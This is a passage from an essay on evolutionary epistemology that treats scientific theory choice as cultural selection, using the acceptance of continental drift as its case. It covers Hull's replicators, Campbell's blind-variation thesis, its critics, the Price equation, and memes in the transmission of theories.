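# Scientific theory choice as cultural selection, and the limits of the analogy

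## The idea that theories are selected

Theory choice is the process by which a scientific community comes to accept one theory over its rivals. The usual description is that scientists compare the rival theories' predictions with their observations and keep the theory that does better. Another description, almost as old as Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859), treats theory choice as a form of evolution. Scientists propose, teach and publish many versions of a theory, and some versions gain adherents at the expense of others. On this view, theory choice is a case of cultural selection, in which ideas or practices become more or less common depending on how readily people adopt them and pass them on.

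The two descriptions are compatible, since scientists may adopt a theory because the evidence for it is good. But they may also adopt it because of who taught it to them, or because it suits the methods they already use. Both kinds of cause seem to have operated in a well-documented case from the history of geology.

### Rival theories of the Earth

Most nineteenth-century geologists thought mountains formed because the Earth shrank as it cooled. In *Continental Drift*, Oreskes describes two versions of this contraction theory. The Austrian Eduard Suess compared the Earth to a drying apple whose skin wrinkles, and held that continents could collapse into ocean floor and ocean floor could become land. The American James Dwight Dana held that continents and oceans had kept their places since the crust solidified, and that pressure at their edges pushed up the mountains. Three findings discredited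 the contraction theory early in the twentieth century. Field mapping in the Alps and Appalachians showed more folding than cooling could produce, gravity measurements showed that mountains float on denser material, and physicists discovered that radioactive elements in rocks produce heat.

In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed instead that the continents had once formed a single mass and had since moved apart. His evidence included matching rocks and fossils on both sides of the South Atlantic and traces of ancient ice sheets in places that are now warm. Geologists proposed variants with different mechanisms. John Joly thought that radioactive heat periodically melted the layer under the continents, letting them move. Reginald Daly thought they slid downhill over a glassy layer, and Arthur Holmes thought convection currents in the Earth's mantle dragged them along.

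Most geologists rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift, and Americans were especially hostile to it. Historians still disagree about why. According to Iseda's review *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, the most serious criticism was that the forces Wegener named were far too weak. Oreskes says it is false that the theory failed for lack of a mechanism, since Holmes and others had proposed mechanisms and geologists had debated them widely. She attributes the rejection mainly to what American geologists already believed: that good science weighs several hypotheses at once and stays close to the data, that the crust floats in one particular way, and that the present is the key to the past. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis suggested that animals had once crossed between continents on narrow land bridges that later sank. American geologists widely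 accepted this idea, even though the only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain.

New evidence reopened the question in the 1950s, when British geophysicists found from the magnetism of old rocks that continents had moved relative to the poles and to one another. In 1960 Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, saw how to test this. Because the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, a spreading floor should carry matching magnetic stripes on either side of a ridge. At a meeting in April 1966, geophysicists saw a profile of the Pacific floor with that symmetry. American opinion shifted toward continental drift within about a year. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* reproduces a report from April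 1967 in which geologists still disagreed about whether the evidence was proof. By the early 1970s, plate tectonics, the theory that the continents ride on moving plates, had unified the earth sciences.

### What selection requires

Calling this episode selection implies that it meets certain conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin stated in their standard form in 1970. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* divides Lewontin's "logical skeleton" of natural selection into three parts. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in the respects that matter (inheritance), and some variants must leave more offspring than others because of how they differ (differences in reproduction). None of these conditions is specific to genes, and Lewontin had cultural inheritance in mind as well as biological.

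Geology in the 1930s had plenty of variation, with two versions of contraction, the land bridges, and at least four proposed mechanisms for moving continents. Teaching and print provided inheritance, since a student who learned Holmes's account from a lecture or a paper understood it roughly as Holmes did and could pass it on. The counterpart of reproduction is adoption, which happens when another scientist takes up a theory, teaches it or builds on it. Between the wars, scientists in North America adopted the land bridges more widely than Wegener's moving continents, but after 1966 the order reversed.

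Selection requires all three conditions. If everyone in a field held the same view, there would be no alternatives to select among. If students formed their opinions without regard to their teachers, a theory's success in one generation would have no effect on its success in the next. And if every theory gained supporters at the same rate, each theory's share of the field would change only by chance.

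### Replicators, interactors and lineages

Lewontin's conditions don't specify what varies and is copied. Biologists argued for years over this "unit of selection". Some said it was the gene, because genes pass on their structure from one generation to the next, and others said it was the organism, because organisms are what live or die. In *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, the philosopher of biology David Hull (1988) replied that the two camps were describing different roles. He defined each role without reference to genes or organisms, so that other kinds of thing could fill it.

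| Term | Hull's definition | Typical case in biology | Typical case in science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications" | a gene | a belief about aims or methods, a problem or its proposed solution, a report of data |
| Interactor | an entity that deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, so that some replicators leave more copies than others | an organism | a scientist |
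| Lineage | an entity that persists indefinitely, changed or unchanged, through replication | a line of descent, such as a gradually evolving species | a conceptual tradition, or the research group that carries it |

Hull took the word "replicator" from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who also coined "meme" for a unit of culture that people copy from one another. Hull defines selection as the process in which the success or extinction of interactors causes their replicators to become more or less common. If the replicators' shares change by chance instead, biologists call this drift, and Hull does not count it as selection.

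Scientists count as interactors because an idea about the sea floor has no contact with the sea floor until somebody devises a test, which in this case meant towing magnetometers behind ships and comparing the magnetic stripes. Scientists also copy the ideas. Hull admits that this differs from biology, where genes build the organisms and take a direct part in their own replication, but he does not think the difference rules out a common account. Not all of Hull's readers assign the roles in the same way. Bradie (1991), in *The Evolution of Scientific Lineages*, takes Hull's interactors to include books and articles, which the 1988 paper classes with computers and brains as carriers of replicators.

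The third term has the strangest consequences. If a theory is a lineage, then two scientists hold the same theory when their ideas share a line of descent, whether or not the ideas are alike. Hull's example is the word "gene", which descends from Hugo de Vries's "pangen" although biologists now apply it in quite different circumstances. Bradie takes the point further. Suppose one scientist teaches a doctrine *p* to a student, who alters it slightly and teaches it to another, and so on down a long chain. The last scientist could believe not-*p* and still, by the test of descent, belong to the same tradition as the first. Conversely, two people who reach the same idea separately do not share a theory. Morley's hypothesis about magnetic stripes would then be a different theory from Vine and Matthews's, a conclusion few geologists would accept.

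Anyone who wants to measure how a theory spreads must first decide who holds it. Some students of evolution avoid this difficulty by using a less demanding framework. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* contrasts the framework of Dawkins and Hull with Lewontin's, and favours Lewontin's as less demanding and more widely useful because it does not require replicators. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) distinguishes three nested families of models of culture: evolutionary models, a subset of these that are selectional, and a subset of those that are replicative. A community's theories could therefore undergo selection even if scientists never copied them faithfully.

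### The arithmetic of spread

Selection has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the share of a field that holds a given theory, and let *w* be the theory's fitness, meaning the rate at which it gains adherents or uses relative to its rivals. The share after one step is

p′ = p × w / w̄

where w̄ (mean *w*) is the average fitness of all the theories in the field, each weighted by its share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* gives this equation as the basic rule of population dynamics, also known as replicator dynamics. The reasoning behind it is plain counting. If a field has *N* members, the theory starts with *N* × *p* adherents and ends the step with *N* × *p* × *w*. The whole field has meanwhile grown to *N* × w̄, and the first number divided by the second is the new share. It follows that a theory's share rises whenever its fitness is above the average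 and falls whenever it is below.

An invented example shows how fast this works. Suppose 10% of a field holds a new theory with fitness 1.2, and the other 90% holds an old one with fitness 1.0. Mean fitness is 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.90 × 1.0 = 1.02, so after one step the new theory has 0.12 / 1.02, or 11.8% of the field. After two steps it has 13.8%. The ratio of new adherents to old starts at 1 to 9 and is multiplied by 1.2 at each step, so it must grow ninefold for the two camps to be equal. The new theory has 49.8% of the field after 12 steps, 54.3% after 13, and 91% after 25. With a fitness of 1.1 instead of 1.2, it would pass half only at step 24.

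In biology, fitness combines survival with reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the cultural equivalents as the probability of transmission and the probability of rejection. The new theory's fitness of 1.2 might therefore mean that, of every hundred adherents, ninety keep it through the step and together recruit thirty newcomers, or that seventy keep it and recruit fifty. Adherents turn over faster in the second case, but the theory spreads at the same rate in both.

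Acceptance of continental drift did not follow that smooth curve. If a tenth of American geologists had accepted moving continents in 1930, and the idea had kept a steady fitness of 1.2 a year, it would have won a majority by 1943. Instead it had few followers in the 1940s and then took over most of the field within a year or two of the 1966 results, so its fitness must have changed. The equation allows for that, since *w* may depend on the state of the environment or on how common the other variants are. New magnetic evidence would count as a change in the environment. Fitness would depend on how common the variants were if geologists joined because others were joining, and Iseda notes that some historians speak of a "bandwagon effect". We could not tell these two causes apart from a record of the shares alone.

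The equation has terms for shares and growth rates but none for truth, so truth can affect the outcome only through *w*, if scientists adopt true theories more readily or give them up less often. The equation doesn't show whether they do. A false theory with a fitness of 1.2 also reaches 54.3% at step 13.

### From Huxley to Hull

In *The Coming of Age of "The Origin of Species"*, a lecture marking the book's twenty-first year, the biologist T. H. Huxley (1880) said that the struggle for existence holds in intellectual life as well as in nature, and that a theory's right to exist extends as far as "its power of resisting extinction by its rivals". Darwinism had by then won over most biologists, but Huxley did not treat this as evidence for it, since plenty of nonsense had also become popular in twenty years. He asked whether the change of opinion might be "a mere eddy of fashion", and answered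 by citing what naturalists had found since 1859, including fossils that linked birds to reptiles and a series of ancestors for the horse. He also foresaw a generation that would accept evolution with as little reflection as its elders had shown in rejecting it.

In the twentieth century Karl Popper built a philosophy of science on a similar picture. He held that scientists make bold guesses, or conjectures, and then try to refute them by experiment. Refutation eliminates the unfit guesses, and those that survive are corroborated for the time being but never proved. As in Darwin's theory, the variants come first and the test afterwards. Scientists do not derive their theories from observations, just as an organism's surroundings do not direct how it varies.

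The psychologist Donald Campbell, who coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974, made the scheme far more general. He held that every gain in knowledge, at any level of life, comes from blind variation and selective retention, in which trials are made without any bias towards those that will succeed, and whatever works is kept. Critics have disputed the word "blind" most. Campbell arranged the results in ten levels, from a bacterium that moves at random until it meets food, through habit, instinct, memory, imitation and language, to science. The higher levels provide shortcuts. An animal that can see, for example, explores more efficiently by looking than by bumping into obstacles. Campbell argued that these shortcuts themselves arose by blind variation and selective retention, and that the same process goes on within them. His later writings emphasised retention more, since a theory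 is lost to science if it is not taught to the next generation.

Stephen Toulmin's *Human Understanding* (1972) moved the focus from single guesses to populations of concepts. On Toulmin's account, a discipline always contains a pool of competing concepts, which enter it through journals, books and conferences, and selection determines which survive. Popper's test was refutation, but Toulmin's selection also includes social causes, so a concept may fail for reasons unconnected with its scientific value. Toulmin also held that standards of rationality are local and themselves evolve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this seems to leave scientific inquiry without any fixed goal, and few others have been willing to accept this view.

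Hull, whose model Bradie describes as a descendant of Toulmin's, objected that most of his predecessors had started from natural selection and reasoned by analogy to science, which invites critics to list the differences. He wanted a general theory of selection that covered both biological evolution and science. His favourite third instance was the immune system, which selects among its responses to foreign substances within a single lifetime and does not pass the results on genetically. If that is a selection process, then much of what distinguishes science from the evolution of species need not matter. Hull also insisted on a mechanism. Naturalists had resisted the idea that species evolve until Darwin explained how, and Hull thought philosophers should demand a similar explanation for theories. The mechanism he proposed relies on scientists' desire for credit and their need to use one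 another's work.

Bradie doubted that the general theory escapes the old difficulty. Hull grants that the specific mechanisms of biological and conceptual change are quite different, which raises the question of how much is explained by calling both "selection". Aristotle, for example, defined motion as the actualization of what is potential, a definition that covered every kind of change, but in giving it he said almost nothing about any of them. Bradie thought that only detailed empirical work on science could show whether Hull's account would do better. Hull offered some in a book-length history of a dispute among biologists over how to classify species.

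### The evolution of minds and the evolution of theories

In 1986, Bradie distinguished two research programmes that share the name "evolutionary epistemology". The first, which Bradie labelled the evolution of epistemological mechanisms (EEM), applies biological evolution literally to the brains, senses and other organs with which animals and people come to know things. The second, the evolutionary epistemology of theories (EET), uses models taken from biological evolution to explain the growth of knowledge itself. For example, EEM covers why human beings are curious, and EET covers why geologists in 1970 believed in tectonic plates.

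Success in one programme lends little support to the other. Natural selection could have shaped every detail of the human brain even if theories change by a different process, and theories could compete by selection however the mind came about. Hull argues that genes cannot explain theory change because it happens too fast. American geologists came to accept continental drift because of what they had learned in the forty years since they rejected it. That is less than two human generations, too little time for gene frequencies among geologists to have shifted enough to matter.

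### Why the model attracts people

The idea appeals partly because selection explains how one thing can come to fit another without anyone planning it. In a 1995 book summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia, Gary Cziko lists three explanations people have given for the fit between organisms and their surroundings: a provident creator, instruction by the environment, and selection. Theories also fit the world, sometimes to many decimal places, and similar explanations might apply. If observation does not simply instruct scientists, as Popper argued, and no one sees the right theory in advance, then guessing and elimination seem to be the best remaining explanation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett extends the idea beyond organisms and theories. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* reports his view that natural selection is an algorithm that produces the appearance of design in any material whose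 parts meet its conditions.

The model also does not require individual scientists to be impartial. Hull describes them as biased, attached to their own ideas and hungry for recognition, and says they seldom refute the views that made them famous. He argues that science corrects itself anyway because other scientists have different biases and lose nothing when a rival's theory fails. On this account, the stubbornness of American geologists needs no special explanation. Not all geophysicists were stubborn, however. Keith Runcorn's group at Newcastle set out to show that the poles had wandered while the continents stayed put, but Runcorn changed his mind when rocks from Europe and North America gave two different paths for the same pole. A selection model can accommodate scientists like Runcorn, but it does not require many of them.

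Finally, the model draws attention to whole communities. Mesoudi, Laland and colleagues (2013), in *The Cultural Evolution of Technology and Science*, count "population thinking" among the main benefits of an evolutionary approach because it explains broad trends by what individuals do when they invent, learn and choose. Hull observes that when members of one research group list the fundamental principles of their shared programme, their lists differ, and they often mean different things by the same words. This fits badly with the textbook notion of a theory as a fixed set of statements. It is more natural to describe such a group as a population of variants, and then to ask what share of geologists had accepted moving continents by a given date, and why.

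The idea still has confident advocates. *How to Break Through the Ceiling of Scientific Progress?* (2026) calls scientific progress "fundamentally a Darwinian process of natural selection" and cites the acceptance of plate tectonics as one example. It also assumes that the theories that endure are those with greater explanatory and predictive power. This assumption about what raises a theory's fitness in a scientific community needs its own evidence.

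## Where new theories come from

The equation for a theory's share of a field applies only once somebody has proposed the theory, because a share of zero stays at zero however high the theory's fitness. A selection model therefore needs an account of how new theories arise. Campbell proposed that variation is blind, meaning that people produce new ideas without any tendency towards the ones that will succeed, and selection then determines which ones survive. Critics reply that scientists guess much better than that. If they are right, selection explains less of the growth of knowledge than Campbell thought, because the theories scientists propose already tend towards the successful ones before selection begins.

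### Campbell's argument

*From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (Campbell, 1997), Campbell's last paper, restated an argument he first published in 1960. Living things have gained an enormous amount of knowledge about the world in the evolution from some virus-like ancestor to a modern physicist. If the learner had known in advance what would work at some step, it would have been using knowledge it already had, and the step would not have been a gain. Real gains must therefore come from exploration that goes beyond foresight, which Campbell calls "blind". The attempts that succeed start out as blind as those that fail, and only the environment they meet determines which succeed.

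Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995) illustrates the argument with a puzzle like one used by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler. A rectangle inside a circle has one corner at the centre and the opposite corner on the circumference, and the task is to find the length of the diagonal that joins the other two corners. It equals the radius, because a rectangle's diagonals are equal and the undrawn one runs from the centre to the circumference. People who miss this at first may look at the figure in several ways before they think of drawing the second diagonal. Cziko grants that their knowledge of geometry limits what they try, but he still calls the attempts blind because nobody can know beforehand which will lead to the solution.

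### Too many possible guesses

Blind search is slow when there are many possibilities. A lock with twenty dials of ten positions each has 10²⁰ combinations, and trying them all at one per second would take about three trillion years. Heintz (2018) explains in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology* that this matters for Campbell because an animal that thought by unrestricted trial and error would be too slow to escape a predator and would waste scarce energy.

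Campbell knew of the problem. Part of his answer was that a search can stop as soon as a guess meets some criterion. The larger part was that searchers have shortcuts. If each dial on the lock clicks when it reaches the right position, a burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 200 trials. The click stands in for the opening of the door, and Campbell called this kind of substitution vicarious selection. Pain works similarly in animals, letting them abandon a harmful habit before it kills them.

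However, a click helps only a burglar who knows what it means, and someone had to discover that meaning. Campbell therefore traced every shortcut back to earlier blind trials, either in the evolution of the species or in the experience of individuals and their teachers. Experts make few wild guesses because they or other people have already made them.

Heintz accepts this for abilities that evolved biologically, but doubts that learning in general works by blind trial. He finds little support in cognitive psychology for Campbell's further claim that blind trial goes on within each shortcut. Campbell's answer also leaves blind variation only a small part in explaining how scientists arrive at ideas, because if they rely mostly on shortcuts, the explanation has to describe those shortcuts.

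### Three meanings of "blind"

Much of the dispute is about what "blind" means. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, distinguishes three meanings that both sides had often confused.

| Meaning of "blind" | What it requires | True of genetic mutation? | True of scientific hypotheses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every variant is equally likely | No | No |
| Undirected | The factors that will select a variant do not affect its chance of arising | Yes, on the standard view | No, according to Kronfeldner |
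| Unjustified | Nobody knows in advance whether the variant will succeed | Yes | Yes |

Some parts of the genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light raises the rate, so biologists do not think that mutation is random in the first sense. But they deny that a mutation becomes more likely because it would be useful. Kronfeldner takes a formal definition of directed mutation from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let *u* be the probability that gene variant A mutates into variant a, and *v* the probability of the reverse. Mutation is directed if *u* is greater than *v* because a has the higher fitness, but not if they differ for some other reason.

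An idea can be directed even if it is unjustified. Suppose a geologist who studies the rocks before drilling finds oil in three wells out of ten, while drilling at random finds it in one out of a hundred. The geologist cannot tell which wells will produce oil, so each choice of site is unjustified. But the choices are directed, because the geologist picks sites for features that indicate oil, which is what makes a well succeed.

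Campbell's argument from foresight proves only that new ideas are unjustified. That is how he explained "blind" in 1974, after complaints that the word was unclear. Kronfeldner objects that this makes the claim trivial. It rules out perfect foresight and the view, which Popper attacked, that observation imprints true theories on the mind, but few people hold either position. Cziko concedes that a selectionist theory of knowledge may look true by definition, but replies that this would not make it false, and that the theory can also be stated in a form that could be refuted.

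Selection can still play a role when variation is directed, as long as some guesses fail and have to be weeded out. Kronfeldner notes that Darwin relied partly on directed variation. Toulmin kept selection while accepting that variation and selection in science are "coupled", meaning that the factors that select ideas also influence which ideas arise. The philosopher L. J. Cohen replied that a theory with coupled variation is no longer truly evolutionary. Their disagreement is partly about the label "evolutionary", but the degree of coupling also affects how much is left for selection to explain.

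### Hypotheses made for a purpose

Thagard (1980), in *Against Evolutionary Epistemology*, argued that the similarities between biological and scientific change are superficial. Scientists form hypotheses intentionally, by reasoning from a puzzling fact to something that would explain it, which philosophers call abduction. Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, quote Thagard's remark that, unlike genes, "theories have people trying to make them better". Joly, Daly and Holmes, for example, were trying to explain how continents could move, whereas tall trees do not make a giraffe's genes any more likely to mutate towards a longer neck.

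Trying to solve a problem does not by itself make good guesses more likely, so the objection needs a mechanism that does. Kronfeldner points to the knowledge a scientist already has, using the example of August Kekulé's hypothesis that the benzene molecule is a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry and of how benzene behaves helped him form the hypothesis, and he then used the same knowledge to judge it. The link between forming and judging the hypothesis was only partial, since the knowledge did not dictate the answer and chance cues may have contributed. But it made a ring more likely than countless structures that a chemist would have rejected at once.

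Nobody can be sure what went on in Kekulé's mind, and Simonton, the psychologist who has done most to defend blind variation, objected that a few historical cases prove little. Kronfeldner therefore adds other kinds of evidence. Experts outperform novices on problems that need a more or less creative solution. Case studies by Howard Gardner suggest that creative people usually study their field for about a decade before their first major contribution. Programmers found that EURISKO, a discovery program meant to be general, produced masses of nonsense unless it had a good deal of specialist knowledge. Accidental discoveries are harder to classify, because the discoverer was not looking for a solution. Kronfeldner thinks that they are probably guided too, since Alexander Fleming's existing knowledge would have made it easier for him to recognise penicillin as useful.

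Heintz finds a similar coupling at the level of the community. The abilities and background knowledge that lead one scientist to an idea also help other scientists to understand it and see its use. Newton invented the calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and its success in mechanics then helped it to spread. In biology the two stages have nothing to do with each other: mutation happens to molecules, while selection depends on how whole organisms fare. (Heintz also doubts that scientists copy ideas faithfully, which is an objection to the model of transmission.)

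Coupling of this kind raises an idea's fitness without necessarily making it more accurate. A mistaken belief shared by a community will both suggest new hypotheses and make the community more willing to accept them. The land bridges of 1933 are a likely example. Geologists who assumed that continents do not move had a reason to think of bridges when they found matching fossils on two sides of an ocean, and their colleagues had the same reason to accept them. Evidence that guesses are guided towards acceptance is therefore not enough to show that they are guided towards truth.

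### Half-wings and rules of thumb

Stein and Lipton made the most detailed attempt to defend the analogy. They grant that scientists' guesses look guided, but argue that much of this appearance comes from haphazard guessing that nobody sees. In an example they borrow from Dennett, a swindler writes to 1,024 gamblers, telling half of them that a team will win its next match and the other half that it will lose. The swindler then drops everyone who received the wrong prediction and repeats the trick with the rest. After five matches, 32 people have received five correct predictions in a row and may be ready to pay for the sixth. A scientist's wrong guesses can go unseen in a similar way, because the scientist made them unconsciously or has forgotten them. A lucky guess may also look guided because it was given a respectable justification later.

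Stein and Lipton do not think that hidden random guessing is enough to explain new theories, since it is hard to believe that Kepler reached his laws of planetary motion that way. Biologists face a similar problem with wings, which are too complex to have arisen from one set of simultaneous mutations. They explain wings by preadaptation, in which an earlier structure, a "half-wing", may have helped its owner to trap insects before evolution turned it into a wing. Stein and Lipton say that heuristics, meaning any rules or habits that restrict what scientists guess, play the role of half-wings in science. Some heuristics are general, such as the rule that a hypothesis should be testable, and others belong to one field, such as a preference for hypotheses close to an older theory. Scientists also model new solutions on admired old ones, which Thomas Kuhn called exemplars.

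A heuristic may have come from another heuristic, but Stein and Lipton hold that the chain must begin with either a blind guess that worked or something inborn. They do not count the blind evolution of the brain as the source of blindness, because evolutionary epistemology would then be true even if every belief were inborn and nobody ever guessed. They think most heuristics are acquired, because heuristics differ between fields and change much faster than genes. For blind guessing at the start of the chain, they cite Kuhn's account of scientific crises, in which scientists have lost faith in the old exemplars and must search for new ones largely without guidance.

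Kronfeldner replies that Stein and Lipton have confused constraint with coupling. A half-wing is a product of past selection that limits which new forms are possible, but it does not make mutations more likely when the present environment would favour them. Existing knowledge limits guesses too, but it is also part of the environment that selects among them. The chemistry by which Kekulé judged the benzene ring was a product of earlier selection among chemical ideas, whereas the tree a giraffe feeds on is not a product of earlier selection among giraffes.

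If, for example, two of a hundred possible hypotheses would work, a constraint that cuts the list to ten without regard to success leaves the chance of picking a good one at 2%, on average. A rule that cuts the list to ten but keeps both good ones raises the chance to 20%. Stein and Lipton call both of these restrictions on variation, and reply to Thagard that a scientist's intentions can only restrict variation. But the critics had pointed to an increased chance of success, which only the second restriction provides.

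The reply therefore restores part of the analogy. Past selection shapes new variation in both biology and science, and some heuristics may well have begun as lucky guesses. But the reply does not show that scientists now produce hypotheses in an undirected way. Baravalle and Vecchi (2016) argue instead that the processes that generate genetic and bodily change are themselves often directed and influenced by the environment. If they are right, biology and science are more alike than Kronfeldner allows, because neither relies wholly on blind variation. Kronfeldner assumes the standard view of mutation but acknowledges that others have challenged it.

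### Evidence from creative careers

Simonton looked for evidence of blind variation in the records of creative people. Kronfeldner reports Simonton's best-known finding, the "equal-odds rule": the proportion of a person's works that succeed, measured by citations, stays about the same throughout a career. If accumulated knowledge guided people towards good ideas, one might expect experienced scientists to have a higher proportion of successes than beginners.

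The finding is weaker evidence than it looks. Citations only measure how finished work was received, and scientists reject many ideas before finishing anything. The proportion of successes may also be far higher than blind guessing would achieve, even if it does not rise with age. The psychologist Michael Mumford also objected that Simonton's data combine many people, fields and social settings, and that a mixture of so many causes would probably look random regardless of how each person thought.

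Simonton's earlier theory made the more specific claim, which went back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, that the unconscious mind shuffles ideas into many combinations and the rare good one comes to consciousness as a sudden insight. Poincaré admitted that this was only a hypothesis. Colleen Seifert and colleagues tested a related prediction in 1995. If insight comes from unconscious shuffling during a break from a problem, the length of the break should affect how often insight occurs, but they found no such effect. Insight became considerably more likely only when people had reached an impasse and then came across a helpful clue by chance during the break. Kronfeldner concludes that the results support the idea of a prepared mind that recognises chance information, though they do not rule out unconscious shuffling.

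Simonton's position has shifted. By 1999 he used "blindness" to mean a lack of foresight, without committing to any mechanism. In 2005 he proposed dropping the Darwinian language, but he later took it up again. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, blamed the long stalemate on both sides' failure to define their terms. He described each idea by how likely the person was to produce it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the person knew beforehand about its usefulness. He argued that the more "sighted" an idea is, the less creative it is. This account is clearer than the older debate but does not settle it. If a creative idea is by definition one whose value its author could not foresee, then creative ideas are blind in the sense of unjustified, but whether they are also undirected remains an open question.

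### How much is left for selection

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, makes it possible to say how much the dispute matters. It divides the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in the things selected. Let *z* be the accuracy of the theory a scientist holds, say the proportion of test cases it predicts correctly, and let *w* be the theory's fitness, with mean w̄. Then

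change in mean accuracy = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / w̄

The first term, the covariance of fitness and accuracy, is positive when the more accurate theories gain more adherents. In the second term, Δ*z* is the change in a theory's accuracy as its adherents revise it or pass it on, and E is the average over the field.

In a hypothetical field, half the scientists hold a theory with accuracy 0.6 and fitness 0.9, and the other half hold one with accuracy 0.8 and fitness 1.1. Mean accuracy is 0.7 and mean fitness is 1.0. The first theory is 0.1 below average on both measures and the second is 0.1 above, so the product of the two deviations is 0.01 for each theory. The covariance is the average of these products, which is also 0.01. If nobody revises either theory, selection raises mean accuracy from 0.70 to 0.71.

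If every adherent also improves the theory by 0.03, the second term becomes 0.03 and the total gain is 0.04. Direct counting gives the same result, because 45% of the field now holds a theory with accuracy 0.63 and 55% holds one with accuracy 0.83, for a mean of 0.74. Three quarters of the gain comes from directed revision and one quarter from selection. If the revisions were blind, so that in each camp as many theories lost 0.03 as gained it, the second term would be zero and selection would again account for the whole gain.

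The philosopher Ronald Amundson made the same point without the algebra. He wrote that selection keeps much of its explanatory force if insightful guesses are only slightly more successful than random ones, but that its role is "much eroded" if they are much more successful. On this view, the dispute about blindness is about the size of the second term, which could differ between fields.

Campbell could still reply that the second term includes selection. Suppose that each scientist thinks of four revisions, which would change accuracy by −0.05, −0.03, +0.01 and +0.03, and keeps only the last. On average the four revisions would lower accuracy by 0.01, so the gain of 0.03 comes entirely from private selection among them. An observer who sees only published theories would take it for directed improvement. Kronfeldner accepts that when good ideas enter a community, this does not prove that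 scientists guessed well, since they may have discarded many bad ideas first. The evidence about how individuals think therefore matters, and most of it indicates that knowledge shapes their guesses as well as their choice among them.

The second term can also be negative. If scientists made no revisions and each theory lost 0.01 of its accuracy when passed from teacher to student, the loss would exactly cancel the gain from selection.

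## How theories are passed on

How accurately a theory passes from teacher to student depends on what the student learns, which is seldom a single thing. A student of sea-floor spreading may learn the phrase itself, the belief that the sea floor spreads and the continents move with it, and the research method of towing a magnetometer behind a ship. The student may also learn a formula, that the speed of the sea floor is its distance from the ridge divided by its age, and a worked problem that uses it. In a typical problem, a magnetic stripe begins 20 kilometres from the ridge, at rock that formed 780,000 years ago, so the floor has moved about 2.6 centimetres a year.

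People can adopt some of these without the others. In 1967 a geologist could use the phrase, solve the problem and tow the magnetometer while still doubting that the continents had moved. People also copy some of them more exactly than others. Students usually reproduce a formula symbol by symbol, but two students who both believe that plates move may have different ideas of what a plate is. Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists learn a theory mainly from its exemplars and less from its stated laws.

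### Theories as memes

Dawkins introduced memes in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). His examples included tunes, catch-phrases, fashions and ways of making pots. Hull applied the word to science. Abrantes and El-Hani explain in *Gould, Hull, and the Individuation of Scientific Theories* that Hull treats a scientific concept as a meme and a theory as a set of memes, comparable to an organism's genes. The predictions that scientists derive from the theory correspond to the organism's body, and scientists test only these against the evidence. Since scientists derive few of the possible predictions, each test bears on a small part of what they pass on. An untested assumption can therefore spread along with the parts of a theory that have passed tests.

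Calling theories memes implies, beyond selection, that theories consist of definite units, that people copy these units largely intact, and that each copy descends from an earlier one. Critics have attacked all three ideas. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, report that researchers in the field, with Dennett as an exception, generally deny that culture spreads by replication.

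### Whether ideas come in units

The anthropologist Adam Kuper objected that an idea about God makes no sense apart from the other ideas in the same religion, whereas genes are separate particles. Scientific concepts also depend on one another. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe used "planet" for any body that wandered among the stars, so they counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth. Someone who adopted the word without the rest of the system would have adopted a different idea.

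Defenders of memes reply that genes depend on their surroundings too. A gene's effect varies with the other genes in the organism, and similar stretches of DNA can have different functions in different species. Biologists can still work out what a gene does within one population, and a historian can likewise trace the concept of a planet among astronomers who all accepted the Earth-centred system.

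This reply deals with context but leaves open how large a unit is. Genes pass directly from parent to offspring, which gives researchers a natural level at which to check a copy, but culture has no such level. Nichols and colleagues repeat an example in which Andrew sings a line of a song and Tim tries to copy it. It is unclear whether a faithful copy needs the same words, the same key or the same emotional emphasis. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, accepts that the unit of culture depends on how finely the analyst looks, with memes nested inside larger memes.

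The choice of unit affects how accurately a theory appears to have been copied. Geologists in 1970 had copied plate tectonics very accurately if the unit is the claim that continents move, but much less accurately if it includes an account of what moves them. Two studies using different units could therefore reach different but correct conclusions about how faithfully the same community passes on theories.

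### Copying and rebuilding

The anthropologist Dan Sperber made a more damaging objection in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). An idea can closely resemble the idea that caused it without being a copy of it. To be a copy, it must also get the information that makes the two alike from the original. Someone who hears a few notes of a familiar song and whistles the rest has not copied the rest, because they already knew it.

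Heintz applies this objection to science, using the proof of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem as an example. The theorem states that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. Written proofs skip many steps, which mathematical readers fill in. A person with no mathematical training could recite the proof without understanding it, but if everyone passed it on by recitation alone, Heintz argues, errors would accumulate until it became nonsense. The proof survives because each mathematician who understands it can repair a faulty version.

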